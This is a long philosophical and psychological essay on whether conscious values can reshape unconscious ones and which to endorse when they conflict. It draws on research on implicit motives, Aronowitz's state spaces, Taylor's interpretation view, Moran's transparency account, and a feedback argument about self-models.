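# Can Conscious Values Reshape Unconscious Ones, and Which Should One Endorse When They Conflict?

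## What are conscious and unconscious values, and how do they come apart?

In psychology, a value is something that matters to a person steadily enough to guide their choices over many occasions. Conscious values are those a person can name, such as honesty, her children or good work. Unconscious values show only in what attracts or repels her and what she keeps choosing. She may have no words for them, or may deny them when someone else names them. Psychologists ask how closely people's stated values match the ones that motivate them, and whether either can change the other. Philosophers ask which values a person should count as her own when the two conflict, and which she should follow.

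Thrash and Elliot (2002) trace the idea through the personality psychology of the 1930s back to Freud, but the modern version has dropped most of Freud's picture. Kihlstrom (2019) points out in *The motivational unconscious* that psychologists who now write about unconscious motivation mean ordinary needs, desires and goals, not primitive impulses that the mind has to hold down.

A conscious, or explicit, value is something a person can state as important and would affirm if asked. An unconscious value is a stable tendency to be drawn to something, repelled by it or guided by it in choice, whether or not the person can state it. For example, a teacher might sincerely say that status means nothing to her, yet join the committees with the most influential members, feel flat in any week when nobody asks for her advice, and warm at once to people who defer to her. She consciously holds that status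 is unimportant but unconsciously values influence. When such a tendency shows itself as a feeling or a snap judgment, it is usually called intuitive.

An urge is narrower than a value. It is a pull to act that depends on a present cue, and the person may not want to have it. The teacher reaches for her phone when it buzzes at dinner, but the pull is gone when the phone is in another room. Her self-model consists of her beliefs about what she values and what kind of person she is. One of these beliefs is "I am not ambitious," which may be false. Endorsement means approving of a value on reflection and being willing to be guided by it. If a friend pointed out her taste for influence, she might endorse it because influence gets things done for her pupils, or she might be dismayed and disown it.

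These definitions allow for unconscious values that a person can discover. The teacher might find hers in an afternoon of honest thought. Conscious and unconscious values can also have the same content, since many people who say they love company visibly enjoy it.

### Wanting, liking and approving

The verb "want" covers several things, which popular writing on willpower often divides into wanting, liking and approving. Wanting is the motivation to do or get something. Liking is the pleasure it gives. Approving is the thought that it is a good thing to do, or that it suits the person one means to be. Each can be present or absent independently of the others, which makes eight combinations, and most people could find examples of nearly all of them in an ordinary month.

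People usually want, like and approve of dinner with an old friend, but any of the three can be missing. A smoker who enjoys every cigarette but wishes he had never started wants and likes smoking without approving of it. Someone still scrolling through her phone at one in the morning, bored and annoyed with herself, wants to scroll but neither likes it nor approves of it. A keen amateur chess player can want to play and approve of the hobby, yet spend most of his games irritated. Many people who swim before work approve of it and like it once they are in the water, but seldom want to go when the alarm rings. Someone can approve of attending the residents' association's annual meeting without wanting to go or liking it. A former gambler may feel no pull toward the casino and disapprove of it, yet know he would enjoy an evening there.

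Clinicians call a wish or habit ego-syntonic when the person feels it as her own and approves of it, and ego-dystonic when it feels alien and she disapproves of it. The craving of a smoker who wants to quit is ego-dystonic. The terms describe a person's attitude toward a desire, not whether the desire is good, so a bully's contempt for weaker people can be ego-syntonic.

In these terms, an urge is wanting something on a single occasion, an unconscious value is mostly a lasting pattern of wanting and liking, and a conscious value includes approval. Endorsement takes a little more than approval. A man who thinks daily piano practice is admirable but would not give up one evening for it approves of it without fully endorsing it. Whether approval also makes an act more likely is a separate, causal question.

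### Stated and unstated motives

The longest-running evidence that people's stated and unstated values differ comes from research on motives. By the early 1950s, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues were measuring the need for achievement by having people write stories about pictures. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger recall in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (2009, reprinted from 1989) that it was clear from the beginning that motives coded from such stories differed from motives of the same name that people reported as their desires or interests. They proposed that these are two kinds of motive, implicit motives that work without the person's awareness and self-attributed (or explicit) motives that people ascribe to themselves. Köllner and Schultheiss, in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (2014), describe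 the proposal as one of two independent systems, one driven by feeling and the other tied to the self-concept, with its values, beliefs and goals.

Research has concentrated on three motives. According to Schultheiss and Koellner (2021), people high in the need for achievement enjoy doing something well or improving at it, those high in the need for affiliation enjoy close and harmonious contact with others, and those high in the need for power enjoy having an impact on other people and dominating them. These motives are few and broad, and psychologists define them by what gives a person pleasure, which is closer to liking than to approving, so they are not quite values in the everyday sense. But they are stable, they guide choice, and the person need not be able to state them, so they fit the definition of an unconscious value well enough to serve as a test case.

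Researchers usually measure implicit motives with the Picture Story Exercise. Participants look briefly at a picture of people in a social situation, such as two women in a laboratory or a couple by a river, then write an imaginative story about it. They repeat this for four to eight pictures. Trained scorers count the imagery that belongs to each motive, using coding rules developed from experiments that deliberately aroused that motive. To measure explicit motives, researchers instead ask participants about themselves directly, using a questionnaire in which they rate how well statements describe them.

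Questionnaire and story scores are only weakly correlated, though they should rise and fall together if people knew their own motives. Köllner and Schultheiss gathered 167 correlations from 56 independent samples, totaling 6,151 people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, they estimated an overall correlation of 0.130 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.183) after correcting for sampling and measurement error. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share 1.7% of their variation, or 0.5% without the corrections. The estimates were 0.139 for achievement, 0.116 for affiliation, and 0.038 for power, the last of which they could not distinguish from zero. They had expected this result for power, reasoning that people are reluctant to admit that they like it, but the intervals for the three motives overlap, so the data do not establish that power is a special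 case.

Even 0.130 may be too high. Older studies tended to find larger correlations, and by about 2000 the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that researchers in the early decades hoped to replace the laborious stories with quick questionnaires and didn't publish results that showed the two disagreeing. However, the average covers single-study correlations ranging from −0.21 to 0.61, and most of the participants were students. Kihlstrom cites Thrash and Elliot's finding that the correlation for achievement was −0.07 among people low in self-determination and 0.40 among people high in it. So some people's self-models may well be a fair guide to their motives, even though people in general are poor judges of theirs.

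### Is the story measure any good?

A low correlation could also mean that one of the two instruments is bad, and critics have said this of the picture stories for decades. Doris Entwisle argued in 1972 that the stories have low internal consistency, meaning that the parts of the test don't agree much with one another, and Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb raised similar points in 2000. Someone who fills one story with achievement imagery may put none in the next, and according to textbook test theory, such an instrument should predict very little.

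In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) had ninety students write stories about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Scorers agreed well (.70 to .86), but internal consistency was as poor as the critics had claimed, between −.02 and .43. Scores from the two sessions correlated at .39 for power, .37 for achievement and .61 for affiliation. The correlations for power and achievement were weaker than the .50 to .60 the researchers had expected from earlier work.

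Their defence is that a person's scores need not be consistent across pictures, because people learn to find achievement in some situations and not in others. One participant may write about striving whenever she sees the laboratory and never when she sees the trapeze artists, while another does the reverse. Each person's pattern of scores across the pictures should hold steady, and it did to a moderate degree, with correlations of .21 to .40 between the sessions. An older defence is that writing one story satisfies the motive for a while and so lowers the score on the next, but Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens looked for this effect in a very large sample and did not find it. Gruber and Kreuzpointner, in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, attribute part of the problem to how consistency is calculated. When they treated each category of imagery, instead of each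 picture, as an item of the test, internal consistency was generally higher.

The standard way to estimate how much agreement this noise could be hiding is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For the stories' reliability, Köllner and Schultheiss used agreement between scorers, which averaged 0.857. That is a generous estimate, because two scorers can agree perfectly about stories that the writer would never produce again. If we instead use the average one-month retest correlation of .52 that Schultheiss and colleagues cite, and keep 0.747 for the questionnaires, the uncorrected correlation of 0.095 rises to about 0.15. If we use an internal consistency of .20 for the stories, it rises to about 0.25, or about six percent shared variation. This rough arithmetic suggests that poor measurement accounts for some of the gap, but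 far from all of it.

Story scores also predict some outcomes, which would be odd if the measure were worthless. Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues (2015) cite work in which the implicit achievement motive predicted income thirty years later. Story scores for achievement tend to predict what people do when they are free to choose how to respond, while questionnaire scores tend to predict what they do when the task constrains them. Kihlstrom notes, however, that these links are weak even by the standards of personality research.

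In the comparison by Schüler and colleagues, three measures of implicit motives correlated only weakly with each other, hardly better than they did with the questionnaires. If all three measured the same hidden motive, their results should agree more closely. It is therefore unsafe to treat anyone's score on a story-based test as evidence of what she really values.

Kihlstrom also questions whether the motives measured by stories are unconscious. Stories and questionnaires differ in almost every respect, and any of these differences might explain why their scores diverge. In studies of unconscious memory, experimenters show people the same cues in both conditions and vary only whether the task calls for conscious recollection. Motive researchers have begun to match their measures more closely. When Thrash, Elliot and Schultheiss rewrote the achievement questionnaire to match the coding categories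 of the stories, its correlation with the story scores rose from .00 to .17. In another study, participants imagined themselves as a character in each picture and answered direct questions, but their answers matched neither the stories nor the ordinary questionnaires. People may also be aware of the motives their stories reveal and prefer not to report them. Kihlstrom concludes that unconscious motives are plausible but "not yet proven".

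The evidence therefore firmly establishes that people's self-descriptions are a poor guide to the motives detected in the stories. There is much weaker support for the claim that people could not find those motives if they looked, so the definition above specifies only that a person *need* not be able to state an unconscious value.

### Values in the way options are divided

Researchers who study motives look for unstated values in what people enjoy and pursue. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz looks earlier, at the list of options a person draws up before weighing them.

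Aronowitz's central case is an imaginary woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law. She later became an atheist and now disavows rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. Her conscious thoughts, emotions, speech and choices are those of a secular person. Yet she sets the Sabbath apart when she plans her week, counts days from sunset, and asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she thinks about lunch. That question can affect what she eats, since someone who asked "spicy or not spicy?" in front of the same refrigerator might well choose something else. Aronowitz holds that Masha values her secular life and also still values aspects of the religious one.

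The argument depends on the idea of a state space, which is a division of the world and one's possible actions into units coarse enough to plan with, since nobody can deliberate over every possible future. Someone deciding whether to work or relax faces a different problem from someone deciding whether to stay in or go out, even if they have the same tastes and know the same facts. Aronowitz gives the example of Hamza, who always picks whichever of his options is best for birds. When buying windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and chooses double-pane, which is slightly safer on average. He knows that a visible coating protects birds far better, but he has not sorted the windows by coating, so he buys one that is worse for birds.

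One natural reply is that such divisions merely reflect values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz grants that in some agents they would. Imagine designing a creature to get out of mazes. One could score each way *c* of representing the maze by

VOR(*c*) = U(π*c*) − C(*c*),

where VOR stands for the value of the representation, U(π*c*) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan one can make with *c*, and C(*c*) is the cost of thinking in those terms. The designer fixes what the creature is after, computes the best *c* and builds it in. The creature's way of dividing up the maze then follows entirely from its goals, and adds nothing to them.

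People do not form their divisions this way. Aronowitz draws on experiments in which participants watch a film and press a key whenever a new event begins. French speakers tend to mark a new event when a moving figure changes direction, and German speakers do not, which matches how each language uses verbs of motion. So habits of division have sources other than what a person currently wants. They are also stored in long-term memory, which is slow to update, and redrawing them each time one's values shifted would be risky and take a lot of effort. A division can therefore remain after the value that produced it is gone. Because divisions have their own history and can carry information about values that a person's present rewards do not, Aronowitz concludes that they are part of valuing in human beings.

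The premises have better support than the conclusion. Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values survive in the way people divide their present options, so Masha's case remains a thought experiment with a plausible mechanism. The language experiments show that divisions can arise independently of present values, but not that a division is itself a value, since nobody supposes that French speakers care more about corners. A sceptic could therefore accept everything in Masha's story and still call "meat or dairy?" a habit with consequences. But the direction of those consequences favors Aronowitz in this case, because by posing meat and dairy as alternatives, Masha will tend to end up with one or the other, as the old rule required. That is enough to count as an unconscious value on the definition used here, a stable tendency that guides choice, though it doesn't settle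 whether Masha has any reason to go along with it.

### Many processes, not a second person

Calling Masha's value unconscious is somewhat odd, since she is aware of thinking "meat or dairy?" But she may not be aware of the value that question expresses. Cases like hers are evidence against the popular picture of the unconscious as a second person inside the first, with its own plans and character.

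Kihlstrom separates several ways in which a motive can be unconscious. A cue that the person consciously sees may trigger a motive automatically, the cue itself may go unnoticed, or the person may be unaware of being in the motivational state. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tested unnoticed cues by showing people happy or angry faces, masked so that nobody consciously saw them, and then offering a drink. Participants who were already thirsty poured and drank more after the happy faces and less after the angry ones, and reported no change in mood. They presumably knew that they were thirsty and that they were drinking, but they were unaware of the faces and their effect. Experiments that try to steer people with unnoticed or incidental cues have had mixed results. Some have failed to replicate, and the average effect across 133 studies of goal priming was modest, so this experiment shows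 what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

Automatic processes are not all of one kind either. Psychologists have traditionally identified them by four features: the right cue always triggers them, they run to completion once started, they take little effort, and they do not interfere with whatever else the person is doing. But Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that these features often don't occur together, and that there may be many more than two distinct modes of processing. So an unconscious value need not belong to the same system as an urge, or as the lapse of attention that made someone miss a face.

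A process can also shift between unconscious and conscious. People pursuing a goal without thinking about it often become aware of it when they meet an obstacle or notice that they are breaking a social norm. Conversely, Fishbach and her colleagues suggest that self-control, which begins as a conscious effort, can become automatic with practice, so that seeing a temptation activates the goal it threatens. For example, a man who quits drinking may go over his reasons at every party for the first few months, but some years later refuse a drink without thinking about them.

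## Is a conscious value a description of something already there?

The man who now refuses drinks without thinking would probably say, if asked, that staying sober matters to him. The teacher says that status does not matter to her. Both remarks sound like reports, which are true or false depending on what they describe. Writers on the subject often call a description the map and the thing it describes the territory. The self-model is then the map, but it is harder to say what the territory is, and without an answer nobody can say what would make the map wrong.

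Whether the teacher is right that status means nothing to her depends on what her claim describes. If it describes what attracts her and gives her pleasure, it is false. If it describes what she would approve of after careful thought, it may be true. If it describes her conduct over the past few years, the answer depends on whether one counts the committees she joined or the promotion she turned down. The weak correlation between questionnaires and picture stories shows that stated values poorly match the first of these, but not whether they match the other two.

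On the descriptive view, a person's values exist before she describes them, and her conscious values are her best guess at what they are. On the constitutive view, how she understands and judges her values is part of what makes them what they are, so there may be no complete fact about them for her to discover beforehand.

Some experiences seem to support the view that a conscious value describes something already there. Nate, an essayist who works to reduce the risk of human extinction, writes that he knows what he is against and is certain that he is also for something, but finds it hard to express what. He writes as though the value already existed and he lacked the words for it. But he might equally have no definite value until he settles on one, and searching for words would probably feel much the same.

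### Moral principles as a model of moral reactions

On the descriptive view of ethics, people look for principles that would yield their quick reactions to particular cases, much as a linguist looks for rules that would yield the sentences native speakers accept. John Rawls suggested that one may at first think of moral theory as an attempt to describe a moral capacity that people already have. When a principle clashes with a strong reaction, people often revise the principle, as one would expect if they were using the principle as a model and the reactions as data.

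The usual example comes from population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be. Suppose someone decides that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. A world of ten billion people with 100 units of happiness each contains 1,000 billion units. A world of 2,000 billion people with one unit each, whose lives are only just worth living, contains twice as much, so it ranks higher. However large and happy the first population is, some much larger population with lives barely worth living will outrank it. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people who encounter it find it repellent, and many look for a better principle.

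Ranking worlds by average happiness avoids that conclusion but leads to another. Start with a thousand people at 100 units. Adding one miserable person at −10 lowers the average to about 99.9, while adding a hundred mildly happy people at 10 lowers it to about 91.8, so by this principle it is better to add the miserable person. A participant in the online discussion *What is the rational response to all of the scientific proof* cites a proof that, on certain assumptions, everyone must accept one of three things: the Repugnant Conclusion, a "sadistic" conclusion like the one above, or the view that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less happiness. The participant had not checked the proof, but population ethicists have published several results of this kind.

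If such a proof is sound, no principle that meets its assumptions can fit all the reactions. A person can keep every reaction and give up on finding a principle, or keep a principle and overrule a reaction, which goes beyond describing it.

Defenders of the descriptive view can reply that a reaction can be a poor guide to a person's values. People who try to picture a life barely worth living may picture one full of hardship, which is worse than the example specifies, and then recoil from the hardship. But anyone who gives this reply needs a way to tell which reactions are reliable. A person needs this before she can decide whether an intuitive verdict should override a conflicting principle, because she has to know whether the verdict expresses her values.

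### Feelings as evidence

A more general version of the descriptive view covers tastes and ambitions as well as morals. It depends on the difference between learning and learning about one's own values. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has learned something, but it need not have any beliefs about what it values. People do have such beliefs, and revise them. For example, someone may say he thought he wanted to be a lawyer until he tried it, or decide that an ambition he had thought was his own was really his parents'.

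On this account, people revise these beliefs as they revise any others. The evidence comes from reward, the brain's internal signals that something is good or bad, which a person may feel as pleasure, disgust or disappointment. These signals are evidence of what the person values, but they are not the values themselves.

Suppose a woman eats escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, without knowing what they are. She enjoys them, so she raises her estimate of how much she values the dish. When a friend tells her what she is eating, she pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted and lowers the estimate. Another friend says they are very good for her. The remark gives her no pleasure, but she believes that she values health, so she raises the estimate again by inference alone. Later, she reflects that she would recoil from putting any insect in her mouth. Her disgust is therefore weaker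 evidence about her values than it first seemed, so she reverses part of the earlier reduction.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence that it rained, but weaker evidence for anyone who knows that the sprinklers were on. To use invented numbers, suppose the woman initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she really disvalues eating escamoles and a 50% chance that she has a built-in aversion to insects. She treats these as independent and assumes that either would be enough to disgust her. The probability of disgust is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. Once she feels disgusted, the chance that she disvalues the dish rises to 0.30/0.65, or about 46%. When she becomes certain that she has the aversion, the chance falls back to 30%, because the aversion would have disgusted her whether or not she disvalued the dish. It would stay above 30% if both causes together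 made disgust more likely than the aversion alone did.

The calculation treats her values and her aversion as separate causes of the disgust. We know roughly what an aversion to insects is, but it is less clear what kind of thing her values are, since nobody has found a separate record of a person's values in the brain. The account allows for this, because people may reason as though they had definite values without having any, just as a man who wrongly believes he owns a dog can reason sensibly about which room it is in.

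The online essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* tries to explain what these beliefs are about with a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere off the screen. Viewers can still recognize the squirgle from one moment to the next, discover a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will still be there later. They can do this because the images are consistent enough that "the same object again" summarizes them far more briefly than a list of every image would. If half the screen suddenly turned blue, viewers would suspect a fault in the television before a change in the squirgle. Similarly, Harry Potter does not exist, but readers can learn things about him and get them wrong. In the analogy, reward signals are the screen, and a person's values are what a compact account of those signals describes.

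The analogy also helps with an objection to the word "discover." A person who tries escamoles and dislikes them has learned what escamoles taste like, which is a fact about the food. A man who worshipped fame at sixteen and is indifferent to it at forty may simply have changed, and he need not assume that he already had the adult value at sixteen. People sometimes say "I thought I cared about that" and sometimes "I used to care about that." The discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* includes a rule for telling discovery from change, which is that a person's values have changed if one set of values summarizes all his rewards no better than two would. Applying the rule would take a record of his rewards over many years.

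It is less clear what someone's values were before she had any relevant experience. Someone who thinks conscious values describe what is already there can say that the woman would always have enjoyed escamoles if she had tried them. Even if that was true before the meal, it is a weaker claim than that she already valued them, and an illness that altered her sense of taste would have made it false.

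Another objection in the same discussion is that the self is the fictional part. On this view, the brain uses reward only as evidence of where to find more reward, and makes up a conscious story about "itself" because this helps with complicated tasks such as cooperating. The objection is speculative, but it points to a gap in the argument. A self-model might persist because it is useful, whether or not it is accurate.

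### Which feelings count as errors?

Viewers who doubt a television's picture of a real object can go and look at the object itself. Nobody can check values this way if the only access to them is through the signals. When a singer with flu finds that singing feels pointless, the illness may be interfering with her response to something she values, or she may value singing only when she is well, and everything she feels fits both accounts.

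She will sing again when she recovers, so her choice matters little. The choice matters more with the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real. The idea horrifies some people, while others would happily plug in if they could forget having done so. Someone drawn to the machine can treat the attraction as a sign of what he values, or as a response to a clever imitation of what he values. If two people have the same feelings but interpret them differently, the feelings alone cannot show who is right.

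Defenders of the descriptive view can reply that established scientific quantities are underdetermined too. In the simplest model of a gas, particle velocities follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a variance proportional to the temperature. Someone who knew every particle's velocity could estimate the temperature closely but not exactly, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same velocities. There is nothing else in the model to measure, yet temperature is still useful and meaningful. This reply implies that people who interpret the same rewards differently started from different assumptions, which are somehow built into their brains.

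The reply answers anyone who thinks a hidden quantity is worth believing in only if the evidence determines it completely. It helps much less with the experience machine. In the gas, the remaining uncertainty is small and shrinks with more data. With *N* independent velocity measurements, it is roughly √(2/*N*) of the temperature, or about 14% with a hundred measurements and 1.4% with ten thousand. Two observers with different starting assumptions will soon roughly agree.

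Disagreement about which feelings are errors need not shrink at all. Suppose that a person's feeling about an option, *r*, is the sum of how much she values it, *v*, and some interference, *e*:

*r* = *v* + *e*.

She observes only *r*. If she adds any amount to *v* and subtracts the same amount from *e*, the two still add up to exactly what she feels. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what this does to a disagreement:

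posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is on one account than on the other. If every possible feeling is as probable on one account as on the other, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. Two people who begin with different views about the machine would then come no closer to agreement, however long they compared their feelings.

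The disagreement can shrink if the same interference shows up elsewhere. If the singer's flu also spoils her enjoyment of food, books and company, she has good reason to blame the flu. Similarly, many people say they care about their parents' health but never look into which hospital is best for them. *Urges vs. Goals* notes that people are just as bad at looking into hospitals for themselves. Few of them are indifferent to their own survival, so a general weakness in turning goals into urges explains the neglect better than the cynical view that they care mainly about seeming dutiful. This is an everyday observation, not a study, and the essay also grants that people systematically understate their desire for status.

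The descriptive view can therefore explain how people detect some errors in their feelings. In cases like the experience machine, where nothing independent shows that the attraction is an error, a person's interpretation depends on her assumptions. Those assumptions may come from past rewards. A curious person, or one who hates being deceived, will probably find the machine repellent. But knowing where her assumptions came from does not show that they are correct. If they help determine her values, then her feelings did not fully determine those values before she interpreted those feelings.

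### Interpretations that alter what they interpret

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1971) gives interpretation a much larger role. He starts from the meaning a situation has for someone. A manager may find an employee's manner respectful, cringing, ironic or insolent, and each gets its meaning partly from its contrast with the others. A manager who learns to recognize irony may reinterpret some of the behavior that seemed respectful last year. These manners are also possible only in a society where some people have authority over others.

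Taylor thinks that feelings and desires similarly depend on the distinctions that a person's language marks. A good novel can help a reader identify an emotion she had not been aware of, and it may also enable her to feel something she could not feel before. Taylor doubts that anyone can draw a neat line between the two. He therefore rejects the idea that words for feelings merely label feelings that would exist without them. But he also denies that people can make just any description of themselves true by adopting it, since others may fairly judge that a description someone gladly adopts is self-deceived. Reaching clarity about oneself is a real achievement, but it also "changes the object known".

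Against the descriptive view, Taylor contrasts bargaining with the sky, which was the same for people who had never heard of Newtonian mechanics as for people who had. He cites reports of traditional Japanese villages whose social life rested on unanimous agreement, where two parties openly pressing opposed aims would already have broken the consensus. These villagers did not have our practice of bargaining under another name, because part of what makes something bargaining is that the people involved see themselves as separate parties who choose to deal with each other.

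Some values seem to depend less than others on the concepts a person has. A woman can like the taste of escamoles without knowing that she likes it or what escamoles are. It is harder to see how a man could value loyalty if he had no notion of what it is to let a friend down.

Taylor's view still allows a person to be wrong about herself. Suppose the teacher comes to see her taste for influence as a wish to speak up for her pupils. If she is right, a committee that never deals with pupils should begin to bore her. If she keeps courting its chairman, her friends can reasonably call the new description an excuse. On Taylor's account, being wrong about oneself is also a kind of bad faith or self-delusion, a fault in what one feels as well as in what one knows.

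If a friend explains the teacher's conduct more clearly than she understood it herself, and she adopts the explanation as her own view, she will behave somewhat differently, so the explanation will no longer quite fit her conduct.

The constitutive view also has a problem with evidence. To persuade someone that an action means one thing and not another, a friend has to interpret other actions, and the person may dispute those interpretations too. Taylor accepts this uncertainty as a permanent part of the human situation, and thinks only an absurdly severe standard of certainty would make it alarming. He may be right, but this doesn't help people resolve their disagreement about the experience machine.

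Taylor's example of the novel also has a simpler explanation. The novel might teach the reader a concept, which might later cause her to have a new feeling that is separate from the concept. Someone who holds the descriptive view could accept this and still deny Taylor's claim that the interpretation is *part* of the feeling. Some of what guides people also seems to persist however they interpret themselves. Masha thought of herself as secular but still asked "meat or dairy?" And if people's motives consisted of their self-descriptions, questionnaires and picture stories should agree far better than they do. Taylor's claim is most convincing for values that a person could hardly have without some conception of them, such as loyalty, independence or honor, and least convincing for tastes and broad motives.

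### Answering by deciding

A person who wonders whether she values honesty usually thinks about honesty itself rather than searching her memory for warm feelings about it. She might imagine living among people who lied whenever it suited them. If she concludes that honesty is worth caring about, she says that she values it. Philosophers call this transparency, because she answers a question about herself by looking through it to a question about the world. The idea is central to Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge.

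A father might ask himself whether his work matters more to him than his children. A colleague could answer from the father's calendar, which might show sixty hours a week at the office and two missed birthdays. The father can look at the calendar too, but it would be strange for him to stop there, as though he were finding out about someone else. He can also consider what his children need from him and make up his mind.

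His answer then resembles a promise more than a forecast. If a woman forecasts that she will arrive at six and arrives at seven, her forecast was wrong, but if she promised to arrive at six, the fault lies in her being late. When the father says that his children come first and then books another trip, his conduct may be at fault rather than his statement. People can still criticize the statement if he was insincere or reasoned badly about what his children need.

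Making up his mind gives him the conscious value, but not yet a steady pull toward his children to match it. A man who has broken the same promise ten times should also consider that record before he makes it again. And some questions can't be answered by weighing reasons; a person doesn't find out whether she enjoys escamoles by reflecting on their merits. Transparency applies best to values that a person holds for reasons, which are often the ones she would call conscious.

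### When the categories fail

Even someone who has described a value correctly, or made up her mind about it, may not know what it requires. People form values in terms of categories such as "my country" or "the sick", which describe the world only roughly. When a category turns out to be wrong or out of date, the value may no longer require anything definite.

In one parable, a dying parent gives a child an old map, a compass and the instruction to go west. Neither knows the world is round. The instruction seems clear for many miles, until the child passes the edge of the map. If the parent wanted the child to travel as far west as possible, the child should keep circling the earth. If the parent cared about longitude, the child has to decide where one lap ends and stop just before it. If the parent had heard of gold a few miles off, the child should have stopped long ago. The instruction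 fits all three aims, and the parent may never have had a view about which was meant.

The same thing happens to real values. A communist Croat who was also a Yugoslav nationalist could put his country first for decades without asking whether he meant its territory, his legal nationality, his people, their language or its political ideals. He had to ask when Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s. He may not have had an answer already, because for most of his life nothing had required him to prefer any of these to the others.

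Better knowledge can cause the same difficulty. Many people learn as children that sick people deserve sympathy, and later face a dispute about whether obesity is a disease. A sensible approach is to stop arguing about the word and ask what depends on it, including whether shaming people helps anyone. This approach supports a reasonable principle, that one should not hurt people when it helps nobody. But it is not the principle they started with, and by thinking more clearly they have lost part of their original value.

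One reply is that nothing has been lost and the value has only been separated into simpler parts. The child in the parable could ask why the parent wanted a journey west and act on the reason. This works when a reason exists and the person can find it, but some people learned sympathy for the sick as a rule with no further reason behind it. Religious ritual is a harder case for this reply. Its defenders often say that it holds the community together, but few would give it up for a television series that did this better, so they value more about the ritual than its effect on the community.

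Even if conscious values describe something already there, an accurate description may have gaps that no further self-examination will fill. The person can fill them only by extending the value to the new case, and there may be several equally faithful ways to extend it. A Yugoslav nationalist who later chose Croatia had not necessarily been a Croatian nationalist all along, though he may well have remembered it that way.

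## How could describing one's values change them?

After the Yugoslav nationalist began to call himself a Croat, he probably read different newspapers, and his neighbors expected him at different parades. Ten years later, the Croatian flag may have moved him in a way it hadn't in 1985. If so, calling himself a Croat helped make him feel like one.

The same could happen on a smaller scale to the woman who ate the ant larvae. After reflecting on her general aversion to insects, she decided that her disgust was weak evidence about her values. On the descriptive view, she corrected a belief. The next time someone offers her the dish, she may feel as disgusted as before and only have a different opinion of herself. Thinking it over may instead have softened the disgust. Or, because she now thinks of herself as someone who likes escamoles, she may keep ordering them, enjoy the taste, and mind the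 larvae a little less each time.

### The feedback argument

The idea that her opinion of herself can alter her reactions leads to the feedback argument, which runs as follows:

1. A person's beliefs about what she values affect how she reacts to things.
2. Those beliefs also affect what she does.
3. The results of what she does strengthen some of her tendencies and weaken others.
4. Her self-model is therefore one of the causes of her unconscious values.
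5. Her unconscious values are also among the causes of her self-model, since she forms it partly by noticing what she feels and does.
6. When two things influence each other, they can sometimes settle into more than one stable combination.
7. So there may be several self-models that would each turn out roughly true if she adopted it, and she can choose among them only as far as her self-model influences the values it describes.

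Most of the disagreement is about how much a person's self-model influences her values. It is hard to deny that it has some influence, because even a slight effect would count. But the claim that she could choose among several self-models is true only if the influence is strong and lasts after her enthusiasm for the new description wears off.

A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, so the forecaster only has to predict what will happen anyway. But a rumor that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Before the rumor, the bank might have survived if people trusted it and failed if they didn't, so a famous banker could have publicly predicted either outcome and been right.

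The argument doesn't depend on Taylor's view that an interpretation is part of the feeling it interprets. Describing a value can change it even if the description and the value are entirely separate, just as a rumor can empty a bank's vault. Someone who thinks that values exist apart from any description of them can therefore accept the argument, but then she can't assume that her values stay the same while she describes them.

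Readers disputed that assumption in the discussion of *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is ought*, the online essay from which the escamoles example comes. One said that a person who claims to be learning about her values implies that her beliefs are converging on some fact, and doubted that desires converge on anything. Another compared growing up to making wine, which doesn't gradually reveal what the wine always was and whose result depends partly on the winemaker. A further reply was that people don't accept just any change in their values, since many would refuse a drug or mind control that gave them new ones. Their values might then have a limited range of possible outcomes rather than a single one, as we would also expect from the feedback argument.

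### Approving of oneself as a reward

Approving of an act may make a person slightly more likely to do it, even though approving is different from wanting. On one account of willpower, people find it mildly pleasant to see themselves acting as they think they should, and this pleasure reinforces whatever they were doing. A man who thinks of himself as someone who learns languages gets a small reward whenever he does something that fits that image. The reward is enough to make him do things that take almost no effort, such as announcing that he will learn Swahili, but too small to outweigh the tedium of studying Swahili grammar for an evening.

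A weak reward can still have a large effect if it motivates an easy act that changes the incentives for a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval is worth 1 unit, telling his friends takes 0.2 units of effort, and studying takes 5. Approval is enough to motivate the announcement (1 − 0.2 = 0.8) but not the studying (1 − 5 = −4). If giving up after the announcement would bring him 6 units of embarrassment, though, he does better to study, since −4 is better than −6. The prospect of embarrassment gives him a reason to study but doesn't make him like Swahili. Two readers of the account suggested, without citing evidence, that announcements can also backfire. One suspected that telling friends about a goal makes people less likely to pursue it, and the other guessed that "I will become a writer" is more likely to have this effect than "I'm going to be writing this evening."

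The account assumes that approving of oneself is pleasant. A later proposal, Approval Reward, tries to explain why. It holds that the human brain has an innate circuit that makes it rewarding for a person when people she likes or admires think well of her, and unpleasant when they think badly of her. Imagining their reaction has a weaker version of the same effect. When she thinks of herself as someone with a bad knee, rather than just about the pain in her knee, she pictures herself much as another person would see her. Such thoughts therefore tend to feel good when they show her doing something her friends would admire. According to the proposal, the desires that feel good in such thoughts are largely the ones she counts as her own, or ego-syntonic.

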